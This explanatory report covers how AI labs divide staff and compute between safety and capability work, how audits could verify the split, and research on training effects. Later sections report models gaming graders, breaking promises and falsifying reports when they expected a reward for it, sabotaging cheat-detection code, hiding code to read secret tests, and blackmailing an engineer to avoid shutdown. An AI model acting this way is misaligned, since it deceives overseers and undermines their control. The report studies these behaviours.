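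Kokotajlo counted how many of an existing group had stayed, so his figure leaves out anyone OpenAI hired to replace those who left, as well as the people who worked on the safety of the company's current models. Some of the AGI safety staff who remained had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects.

Researchers who leave OpenAI may do the same work at another company, so their departures can reduce OpenAI's safety staff by more than the industry's. Schulman went to Anthropic, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. In February 2025 he joined Thinking Machines, a startup founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, left in November 2024 and also joined Thinking Machines.

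In February 2026, OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer first reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist". It is debatable whether this was a safety team. Platformer says OpenAI created it in 2024 to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. The TechCrunch story *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) cites OpenAI's description of the team's work as keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Another version of the TechCrunch story, quoted on the website Ftrain, says the team's job was to communicate the mission to the public and to employees.

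A team of seven could not have changed OpenAI's safety share much. If all seven had been among the 200 safety staff and had then moved to unrelated work, the share would have fallen from about 4.4% to 4.3%.

Safety researchers were leaving Anthropic as well. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers at both companies publicly left within about a week that February. They included Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. According to Intelligibberish, Sharma's departure letter described "constant pressures to set aside what matters most".

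OpenAI also denies closing its Preparedness team, which assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and gave its work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Constantin (2026) relayed that report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and later added OpenAI's denial. OpenAI said the team still existed and that the research leaders for each kind of risk all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

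In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so the number of safety staff may be the same as before. Constantin was concerned that no single team would have a complete view of a model's risks, and counting staff can't show whether any team does.

Total staff has clearly grown since 2024, but there is much less evidence about safety staff. Anthropic's workforce grew about 5.6-fold in 21 months, so its safety staff would have had to grow just as fast to keep the same share. OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, with hiring focused on product development, engineering, research and sales. At that size, it would need about 356 safety staff to keep their share at 4.4%. If it still had 200, the share would be 2.5%.

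### Counting publications

Staff records are private, but anyone can count what the companies publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) covers 59 OpenAI blog posts going back to 2016, 86 Anthropic blog posts going back to 2021, and the 233 papers in Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

Finke gave only the titles to a Google model, Gemini-Flash-3, and asked for the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no, then used a regression to estimate how the chance that an item was about safety had changed over time at each company.

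Anthropic's safety share trended clearly downward, which surprised Finke. OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's appeared to rise slightly. Finke plotted these shares as curves rather than giving one percentage for each company. He concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only current output might rank it level with OpenAI.

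The samples are small for conclusions like these. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year. If half of one year's posts were about safety, the 90% margin of error for that year would be about 20 percentage points either way. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, which gives a margin of more than 30 points. The regression is more precise because it combines years, but Finke acknowledged when reposting the study on a forum that the ranges for the companies overlapped or nearly did.

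Rounding is another problem because it discards mixed work. If ten posts each had a 40% probability of being about safety, none would count as safety posts, although the model's estimates imply about four. Titles can also be misleading, since a post named after a new model may be mostly about its safety tests.

One reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment website, which Finke had not searched. This makes Anthropic's safety share look too low. For example, if 40 of the 86 posts Finke found were about safety (47%), adding 30 missed safety posts would raise the share to 60%. If Anthropic published a growing share of its safety work on the separate site, that could also explain some of the downward trend. Finke agreed that a second version should include the site.

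Another reader objected that Google DeepMind does much more science unrelated to its Gemini language models than the other companies do. It can publish this work freely, which makes its safety share look low. In a hypothetical example, if 35 of its 233 papers were about safety, the share would be 15%. Leaving out 100 papers on unrelated science would raise it to 26%. Researchers could make this correction by sorting the papers by topic.

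Secrecy is harder to correct for. The same reader said that companies rarely share research that improves their best models, while many still publish commercially useful safety work. This makes safety's share of publications higher than its share of research. Suppose safety is 10% of a company's research, and the company publishes 80% of its safety work but only 20% of the rest. Out of 100 projects, it publishes 8 on safety and 18 on other subjects, so safety is 31% of its publications. If it later publishes only 10% of the other work, safety's share rises to 47%.

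OpenAI's upward trend could therefore come from more safety research, more secrecy about capabilities, or both. Finke suggested that successful capability research might still be published after a delay of about six months. The reader disagreed and thought only private data could answer the question.

Companies also hold back some safety work, which lowers safety's share of published research. Kokotajlo told Goldman of a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind told Finke that they found it harder to get resources or permission to publish. On balance, secrecy probably still makes safety's share of the work look larger than it is, because the companies have stronger commercial reasons to hide capability work.

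Finke also counted every item equally, whether it was a short blog post or a paper that took a large team a year. OpenAI seems to be more selective than Anthropic about what it puts on its blog, and DeepMind's index lists papers rather than posts. Finke suggested using research papers for all the companies and weighting them by the number of authors. That would bring the study closer to measuring staff time but would still leave out unpublished work.

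Because of these biases, the study is better evidence of what companies choose to publicise than of how they divide their research. Finke similarly suggested that Anthropic's decline may have occurred simply because the people working on products such as Claude Code started to publish more.

### Why staff and compute shares differ

Safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so safety's share of research staff can be much larger than its share of research compute. A few dozen people may run a training job on tens of thousands of chips.

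The size of the gap depends on one ratio. Let p be safety's share of research staff, and let r be the compute used per safety researcher divided by the compute used per other researcher. Safety's share of research compute is then

pr ÷ (pr + 1 − p).

The table uses Anthropic's 6% of R&D compute to calculate the implied share of research staff for different values of r. Anthropic has not published r, so these shares are illustrations rather than estimates.

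| Compute per safety researcher, compared with other researchers | Safety's share of research staff, if its compute share is 6% |
|---|---|
| twice as much | 3% |
| the same | 6% |
| half | 11% |
| a third | 16% |
| a fifth | 24% |

Converting the staff and compute shares to dollars gives a rough combined share. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel and $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If safety staff accounted for 10% of the personnel costs and safety research for 4.4% of the compute costs, safety spending would be about $315 million plus $394 million, or 5.9% of the combined $12.1 billion. This is much closer to the compute share than to the staff share because Anthropic spends nearly three times as much on compute as on people. Much of the personnel cost is company stock, so the weighting also depends on how accountants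 value that stock.

### When AI does the research

Headcount becomes less informative as AI agents do more of the research. Anthropic found that Claude led about 26% of its R&D tasks in August 2026, and a count of employees doesn't measure how many of those tasks concerned safety. Suppose 10% of the tasks led by people were about safety. With the same number of safety staff, safety could make up 8.7% or 15.2% of all tasks, depending on whether 5% or 30% of Claude's tasks were about safety.

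Anthropic omitted a count of safety staff from its public measures of AI development. Hiring and training researchers takes months, but a company can reassign thousands of AI agents in an afternoon, so it could greatly expand or cut its safety research without changing any employee's job.

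## Can a company's split be classified and checked?

Even a company that counts every chip-hour correctly could have trouble saying what share went to safety, because much of the work makes a model both safer and more useful. RL from human feedback, the best-known case, made InstructGPT both more truthful and more useful. The compute for that stage can't be split between the two improvements, because the same changes to the weights produced both.

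Tools for overseeing models raise the same problem. Suppose a team builds a monitor that detects when a coding model deletes the tests its program is supposed to pass. The monitor is a safeguard if the company runs it alongside a released model, but it improves capability if the company uses it as a grader in RL, because the model stops earning rewards for broken code and learns to write code that works.

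*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, predicts that most research will mix safety and capability. It also predicts that a regulator would find it very hard to separate the two, partly because the company knows much more about what each project is for.

### Sorting work by its results

Classifying a project as safety work because it raises safety scores, whatever its purpose, can mislead. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed why in *Safetywashing*. They collected dozens of language models' scores on common tests of knowledge and reasoning, and reduced them to one capability score per model, the single number that best accounts for the differences between models. Then they checked how closely each safety benchmark followed that score.

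Scores on several popular safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability. These included a test of moral judgement and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A developer could therefore report progress on safety benchmarks by training a larger model, without giving safety any extra attention. Scores on other tests, such as those of how well a model resists attempts to get around its refusals, were much less tied to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where knowing less counts as safer, more capable models did worse.

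Even the choice of formula can decide the matter. A model is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. One way to score this is the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Imagine a model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, and another that is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. The second model looks better only because it knows more. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores tracked capability closely, while a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy did not.

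They proposed defining safety work as work on goals that can be separated from general capability by measurement. More recent results suggest that this is possible for some work. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on documents about well-behaved AI improved a model's conduct without raising its capability scores. The effects were not separate in Olmo 3's extended RL, where training on skills and chat also raised the model's safety score.

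Correlations across models are seriously limited as a way to classify compute, though. They show what a test measures, but an auditor can't use them to determine whether a particular experiment made models more capable. A company runs thousands of jobs whose effects nobody will ever measure separately, so whoever fills in the accounts has to classify most of them from a description of the work.

### A definition that over-counts capability

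Westover and Sheffield wrote their definition of "capabilities activities" for use in limiting how much compute companies put into making AI more capable. They wanted the definition to meet three conditions. Cutting the compute for these activities should slow AI progress substantially. That should hold even if companies rearrange or rename their work to escape the label. And reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps.

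Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does is a very simple definition that meets all three. They object that a limit on everything would also limit safety research and the public's access to models. They value that access because it spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. So they exclude some kinds of work from the capability total, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If these two exclusions prove too hard to judge consistently, they would drop one or both and count that work as capability too.

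Their rule for doubtful cases is that wrongly counting harmless work as capability work is much more acceptable than missing real capability work. Anthropic likewise kept mixed work out of its 6%.

This rule is sensible in an adversarial setting, but it could push companies towards safety work that is easy to label, whether or not it is the most effective kind. A developer can make a model safer by building good conduct into its main training or by adding a separate classifier afterwards. The training is more likely to count as capability. If the company's capability compute is limited, the training leaves less of it for other uses, while the classifier doesn't count against the limit.

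Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, however they are classified. This is reasonable for most purposes, and it saves auditors from arguing over thousands of tiny jobs. It is less reassuring if a researcher with a small budget finds a much more efficient way to train models. Westover and Sheffield's limit would then have to work by restricting the compute available to exploit the discovery.

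### Four borderline cases

Dean and Larsen list what typically counts as capability work: experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports these. Their list, together with Westover and Sheffield's principles, settles some cases fairly easily.

Training a model on a constitution would probably count as capability training if the company does it inside the main RL stage, where the same run also teaches coding and science. A separate round of fine-tuning on examples of honesty and refusals is easier to classify as narrow safety work. But it may use too little compute for the classification to matter, like the hypothetical conduct examples that used 0.003% as much compute as pretraining. The classification matters most when developers generate many answers and grade each one against a long document,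 which is also when they are most likely to be rewarding helpfulness along with everything else.

An RL environment that penalises cheating is harder to defend as safety work. Suppose a set of coding tasks uses 100 units of compute and a cheating detector adds 5. The detector makes the model more honest about its work, but it also makes the reward more accurate, so the other 100 units teach more real skill. A rule that over-counts capability would put all 105 units on the capability side. Counting only the detector's 5 units as safety would be a fair compromise if the detector were separate software with its own job records. Without such a compromise, a company that removed the detector would report less capability compute even though its model would be less honest.

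Interpretability research seems to fit the safety exclusion, but it can also improve capabilities. An experiment that looks for signs of deception in a finished model would do little to improve its mathematics. Researchers can use the same techniques, however, to find out why a model fails at long calculations and then change the training to fix it. An auditor would have to ask how the developer used the results, and the answer might change a year after the experiment.

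A misuse classifier that screens customers' requests is the easiest of the four to categorize, since Dean and Larsen list such classifiers separately, outside R&D. But the category depends more on how the company uses the classifier than on the tool itself. Using it to remove dangerous material from pretraining text is data filtering, which they list as capability work. Developing the classifier is R&D, and probably narrow safety work.

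Dean and Larsen define capability compute as compute with any positive effect on capability, but they describe other R&D as having "minimal" effects, so interpretability research with a small benefit to capability could fit either description. They acknowledge that a crisp definition is hard to find and don't think the exact boundary matters much, as long as nobody can use the non-capability side for work that greatly improves models. That is probably right if the goal is to limit capability research. The boundary matters more for measuring safety's share, which is small enough that a few disputed projects could double it.

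### How verified disclosures would work

Physical measurements can help check a company's split. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers it possible to verify the amount and allocation of compute now or soon, and notes that inspectors can examine a machine's operations per second, memory and connections to other devices. Checking is also easier because only a few companies have enough chips to matter. But these measurements don't show why a company ran a job, so an auditor also needs the company's records.

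Dean and Larsen describe how a company could produce the audited reports that Lifland called for. The company would first log the chip-hours, chip type and time for every workload. For an R&D job, it would also log the owner, the code and the datasets, along with any AI agent that started the job and any other jobs or agents that the job started. An auditor could then trace a chain of automated work from start to finish.

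For inference, the company would record the model, the number of tokens, the account, and whether any output later fed into training. It would keep transcripts unless it had agreed not to retain a customer's data. The record of each monitoring job would link to the work it monitored. Readers could then see where the compute Anthropic used to watch its own agents had gone, which could answer one of the open questions about its July figures.

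Next, the company would convert its chip hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, so that an hour on an old chip would count for less than an hour on a new one. No single ratio is right for every job, because a chip that is three times as fast as another in training may not be three times as fast at generating text. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios, which would let readers redo the conversion with different ones.

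The company would then classify the jobs, using AI for some and people for others, and estimate how much compute sat idle, including spare machines, machines under repair, and new equipment not yet in use.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% |
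| Idle | 7% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Other R&D | 4% |

The numbers are not estimates for Anthropic, OpenAI or any other company. The 2% line is compute that served customers, but Dean and Larsen include it in the capability total, bringing that to 66%, because the company learned from the output. "Other R&D" covers any R&D with little effect on capability, not just safety research, so even an audited 4% would be an upper limit on safety research.

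The company would publish its figures regularly, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies that an outside auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 non-capability projects, chosen so that a project with twice the compute is twice as likely to appear. The auditor would check the disclosure.

The sample is a clever feature. If a fraction x of the non-capability compute really belongs to capability projects, the chance that at least one of them turns up among the 30 is approximately

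1 − (1 − x)³⁰.

That is 26% if x is 1%, 79% if x is 5%, and 96% if x is 10%. A company that mislabelled even 1% throughout a year of fortnightly reports would almost certainly have to describe at least one mislabelled project. Readers would still have to recognise it from the company's own description. The sample also covers only the work that the company classified as non-capability R&D, so it doesn't check the customer and idle lines, which are much larger in the example.

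### What an audit could miss

According to Lifland, an auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see went where the company says and that the company has no other compute. The second check is harder, since the records of visible jobs can all be accurate while the prohibited work happens somewhere else. Lifland argues that almost any rule about AI development depends on the second check, including rules that don't mention compute. For example, a company required to monitor its agents could do so only on the machines the auditor knows about.

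Companies could also get capability work done outside their own accounts. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a company that pays another business to generate training data or practice attempts and then receives the results. The first company's books would show a purchase or an ordinary customer, even though the compute went to improving its models. The project therefore suggests that companies under a compute rule agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Dean and Larsen would have companies state in their reports that they are not using outside compute in this way or misclassifying capability work.

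The figures can be wrong even if nobody lies. If executives want a higher safety share, managers will learn which descriptions get a project classified as safety, and researchers will learn to write them. Dean and Larsen worry about this, as well as about dishonest executives and staff who deceive their own leaders. They think a legal duty to report would help with some of these problems, because a chief executive and board who could be punished for a false disclosure would want to check the numbers themselves.

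They don't consider their basic version strong enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have the most reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure, but this estimate has not been tested on a real company with a strong motive to cheat. They also say that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

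Even with an error of that size, an auditor could easily tell a company using 66% of its compute for capability from one using 20%. But the error would be at least about as large as the whole 4% line for other R&D in the example. If it means six percentage points of all compute, it is larger than that line, and if it means 6% of the capability figure, it is about four points. An auditor could therefore show convincingly that a company had moved a large amount of compute out of capability research, but not whether safety research got 3% or 6%.

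An auditor checking a small safety share would do better to start with the safety projects, because there are far fewer of them and the company has an interest in helping the auditor find them all. The auditor could confirm each project's chip-hours, reject the doubtful projects, and add up the rest to get a minimum for safety compute. The auditor would also need the company's total compute to calculate the percentage, but a 6% error in that total would move a 4% share only to about 3.8% or 4.3%.

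### Publishing the work instead of classifying it

The AI Futures Project suggests avoiding the classification problem. A company would set aside some compute for safety and publish the code and results of everything it ran there. If it used that compute for capability research, it would pay the full cost while its competitors benefited for free. Auditors would mainly have to confirm that the company had published the work, which is much easier than deciding what the work was for.

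The most useful safety experiments often involve a company's best models and its production code. If researchers had to publish everything, they would hesitate to use these and might work on less relevant systems instead. The project would therefore allow agreed exceptions to publication, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture, and let researchers appeal to the auditors for more. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any capability gains were published. The project would start with a low requirement of about 5% of compute, so that little would be lost if companies used all of it for capability.

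It also describes an alternative in which the safety work stays private. Auditors would check that each project is safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by applying any capability insights from it to its best models. This treats spillover as a quantity instead of classifying every project as either safety or capability. The project does something similar in its own modelling, where it assumes that safety research using 25% of a company's compute would advance capability as much as an extra 5% spent on capability directly, so each unit of safety compute counts as a fifth of a unit of capability compute. The true fraction must vary enormously between, say, a study of deception and a better reward model. Still, outsiders would learn more from a published spillover estimate for each large project than from a label.

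### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, use outside assessors, protect their models from theft, and make sure staff follow the framework. The law does not require them to disclose how much compute, money or staff time goes to safety, and it sets no minimum for any of these.

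Dean and Larsen recommend that companies put compute disclosures into these frameworks anyway, as a first step. SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are complying with their own frameworks, so a company that promised accurate disclosures and then published false ones could face a penalty. But the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would protect many arguable classifications. Its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If the reported spending is right, Anthropic's compute probably cost more than that every half hour in July 2026. These limits help explain why Dean and Larsen want to move the reports to a channel with more serious liability, such as financial disclosures.

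The European Union comes closer to requiring companies to provide resources for safety. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers models that pose systemic risks, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that sign the chapter agree that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing those risks. The resources named in the code are staff, money, information and computing power.

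The code doesn't specify how much is appropriate. The EU's AI Office could challenge a company that gave its risk managers almost nothing, but it would have to base its case on the risks involved. The commitment covers risk management, which overlaps only partly with safety research and value training, so a company might satisfy it with a well-equipped testing team and no long-term alignment research.

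The AI Act also requires developers to document the computing resources they used to train a model and to give this information to the AI Office on request. They only have to report the total, not how it was divided between capability and conduct, and the public has no right to see it. Under the code, signatories also send the AI Office their safety frameworks and model reports, but they publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office could therefore learn a good deal about how a company provides for safety that the public doesn't know.

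### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Without a legal duty, outsiders can check only what companies allow. Anthropic has said that it will place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The evaluators are to verify its safety practices, report incidents, and monitor key measures like the ones it published in September 2026. Those measures include compute allocation, so the evaluators' role appears to cover it. In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Monitoring allocation figures could still be much less thorough than auditing them, since an evaluator might only review a spreadsheet that the company had prepared.

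OpenAI announced a different scope for its four embedded assessors, covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring. That doesn't clearly entitle them to examine how it divides its compute, but the subject could come up indirectly because OpenAI monitors its riskiest work. To check whether that monitoring is complete, an assessor needs a list of all the work that should be monitored. By Lifland's reasoning, such a list has to account for all the company's chips.

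To do a proper audit, either group would need the job records and independent evidence of how many chips the company has, such as rental contracts or electricity bills. It would also need to be free to publish a disagreement. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies could reasonably regard detailed compute figures as commercial secrets. An evaluator could avoid much of this conflict by confirming only the percentage, the rules for classifying mixed work and the margin of error, which would reveal little to competitors about how many chips the company has.

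## Does capability training weaken trained values, and what does more value training buy?

An audited figure for the split between capability and value training matters mainly if the split affects how models behave. Researchers have tested this by tracking how a model's behaviour changed during capability RL, and by adding value training to see how much misbehaviour it removed. The earliest studies instead measured whether value training makes models worse at everything else.

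### The alignment tax

OpenAI's researchers found in 2022 that RL from human feedback made InstructGPT worse at reading comprehension, common-sense reasoning and translation from French. Replaying pretraining text during RL removed much of this loss, although InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on translation and some of the reading tests. In the same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the loss depended on a model's size. Their small models got worse at a wide range of language tests after the same kind of training, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. The loss was also mild in Tice and colleagues' experiment with documents about well-behaved AI, even though their model was small.

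A developer can also give up capability on purpose. To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement, and the model is still a capable hacking tool. Moonshot also published the weights in November, so other people could try to train the missing material back in.

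Deleting data takes little compute. This kind of alignment tax mainly affects customers who wanted the lost skill for legitimate work, such as testing their own defences. A company could therefore incur a noticeable alignment tax without any visible change in its safety share.

### How capability training changed o3

RL on checkable tasks may teach a model to do whatever its grader rewards instead of what its developers want, which is a more serious worry than lost test scores. The difference does not show in the model's behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls following the grader "reward-seeking". The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, detected it by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed too.

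They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented memos, news articles and academic papers, about 20 million tokens for each copy. One copy learned that the grader prefers a certain programming style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The styles were neutral, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither made the code better. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated

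gap = logit(rate of the style when the grader prefers it) − logit(rate when the grader opposes it),

where the logit of a rate p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). A positive gap means that the model followed the grader over the leadership. Using logits keeps the gap from shrinking artificially when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified which group each version was trained to please. It did worst with the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader over users on three of four tests.

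They then applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a capability-focused RL run. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. This held whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law on coding style. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, with no grader involved, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests but mixed on the other two.

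Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty instead. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while the leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could not complete its task without that tool.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
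|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one (last column, calculated from the rounded rates). The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. Its honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report to regulators.

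These checkpoints had received no safety training, so the experiment shows what capability RL produced by itself, not whether it weakened values the model already had. Later safety training might undo the effect or only hide it. In a discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning wrote that the effect was "definitely not completely undone".

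Some newer models show signs of similar behaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at the highest rate METR had detected in any public model under its standard test setup. For example, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what was in a secret set of tests. They also cite Anthropic, which monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. Those episodes did not mention grading, and the model never wrote about it.

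The o3 result may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (December 2026) reported using the same method on Olmo 3 before and after its RL on checkable tasks and not finding the effect. Olmo 3 had already trained on tens of thousands of safety examples, which may have protected it. Its RL stage was also probably far smaller than o3's, so it may have stopped before reward-seeking could develop. Both explanations fit the result, but they have opposite implications for how much value training a company needs.

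### Cheating that spreads

Capability RL can also change a model's behavior by rewarding cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They took a pretrained model, told it about ways to cheat on programming tasks, and trained it with RL on real Anthropic coding environments where those tricks worked. One trick made a program exit early with a code that the testing software counted as a pass.

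The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. They had chosen environments that were easy to exploit and given the model the tricks for exploiting them, so the 12% shows how far the misbehavior can spread but is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

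Ordinary value training, using RL from human feedback on chat conversations, made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training helped. So did telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable in that setting, which stopped most of the wider misbehaviour even though the model still cheated. Højmark and colleagues caution that this technique can still have undesirable effects.

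They also found a link between cheating and reward-seeking. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. On one style choice, the original model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version shifted by 86. The increase was much smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

Models can discover such exploits without anyone explaining them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with hidden loopholes, including one in which a model could tamper with its own reward and one in which it evaluated itself. Models trained with RL often found and used the loopholes.

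Better graders may reduce this problem more than extra value training would. If the testing software had detected the early exit, the model in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment would have received no reward for it. But a company's reported safety share might not reflect this improvement, since work on graders often counts as capability research.

### Why more varied training could favour reward-seeking

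Companies are adding both RL environments and RL compute, which now often exceeds pretraining compute. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) puts the number of environments for agent training at about a million. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring why some traits become more common during RL. The framework predicts that, with total compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

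Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose each environment has its own trick that earns a high reward only there. At first, the model tries the trick in 1 of 100 attempts, and the odds double with every 10 training updates in that environment. Reward-seeking, which here means working out what the grader will check, starts in 1 of a million attempts. Its odds double only every 50 updates because it gives a smaller advantage, but it works in every environment.

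A local trick needs about 7 doublings to occur more often than not, which takes 70 updates in its own environment. Reward-seeking needs about 20 doublings, which takes 1,000 updates spread over any mixture of environments. The developer can run at most 5,000 updates in total.

| Number of environments | Updates in each | Updates needed for all the local tricks | Updates needed for reward-seeking | What the model learns first |
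|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 350 | 1,000 | local tricks |
| 100 | 50 | 7,000 | 1,000 | reward-seeking |

With 5 environments, the model learns every local trick early. Nearly all its attempts then get the maximum score, so RL has little left to reinforce and reward-seeking stays rare. With 100 environments and the same amount of compute, the model gets too little practice at any local trick to learn it, but every update trains reward-seeking. The switch from local tricks to reward-seeking comes at about 14 environments.

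An earlier toy model, in *Physics of RL*, gives a similar result. Even if reward-seeking starts out much rarer, enough extra variety lets it dominate by the end of training. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, so offsetting each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires multiplying variety by about the same factor.

Honestly trying to do what the user wants also earns rewards in most environments, so training on varied environments should help it spread, just as it helps reward-seeking spread. Which strategy spreads faster should depend partly on how often the grader rewards something the user did not want, and partly on how common each strategy is when RL begins. A developer can influence that starting mix with value training before RL. Geodesic, a research group that studies models at this stage, describes "rich-get-richer dynamics"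 in its own toy model of RL. RL can only reinforce what a model does, so a habit that appears in 10% of attempts has ten times as many chances to earn a reward as one that appears in 1%.

### Training Claude on reasons

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on what value training achieves. In 2025, its researchers found that models from several companies, including Claude 4, would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude's failures mainly to a gap in its value training. Nearly all of that training consisted of chat conversations, but in the scenario Claude was acting as an agent with tools such as email.

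They tested fixes by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets. Their main measure was how often the model took the harmful action, averaged over three kinds of fictional scenario: blackmail, sabotage of a competitor's research, and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
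| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The most obvious approach, training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in nearly the same situations, barely helped. To get better examples, the researchers gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, then removed those instructions before training. The new answers usually discussed why the harmful action was wrong, while many of the earlier ones had ignored it. With about the same amount of data, the rate of harmful actions after training was a fifth of the rate with the plain examples.

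The advice dataset did as well as the largest set of scenarios, using about one twenty-eighth as many tokens. In its conversations, the dilemma is the user's rather than the AI's, and the AI has no tools. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it using the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, hardly better than with no added data.

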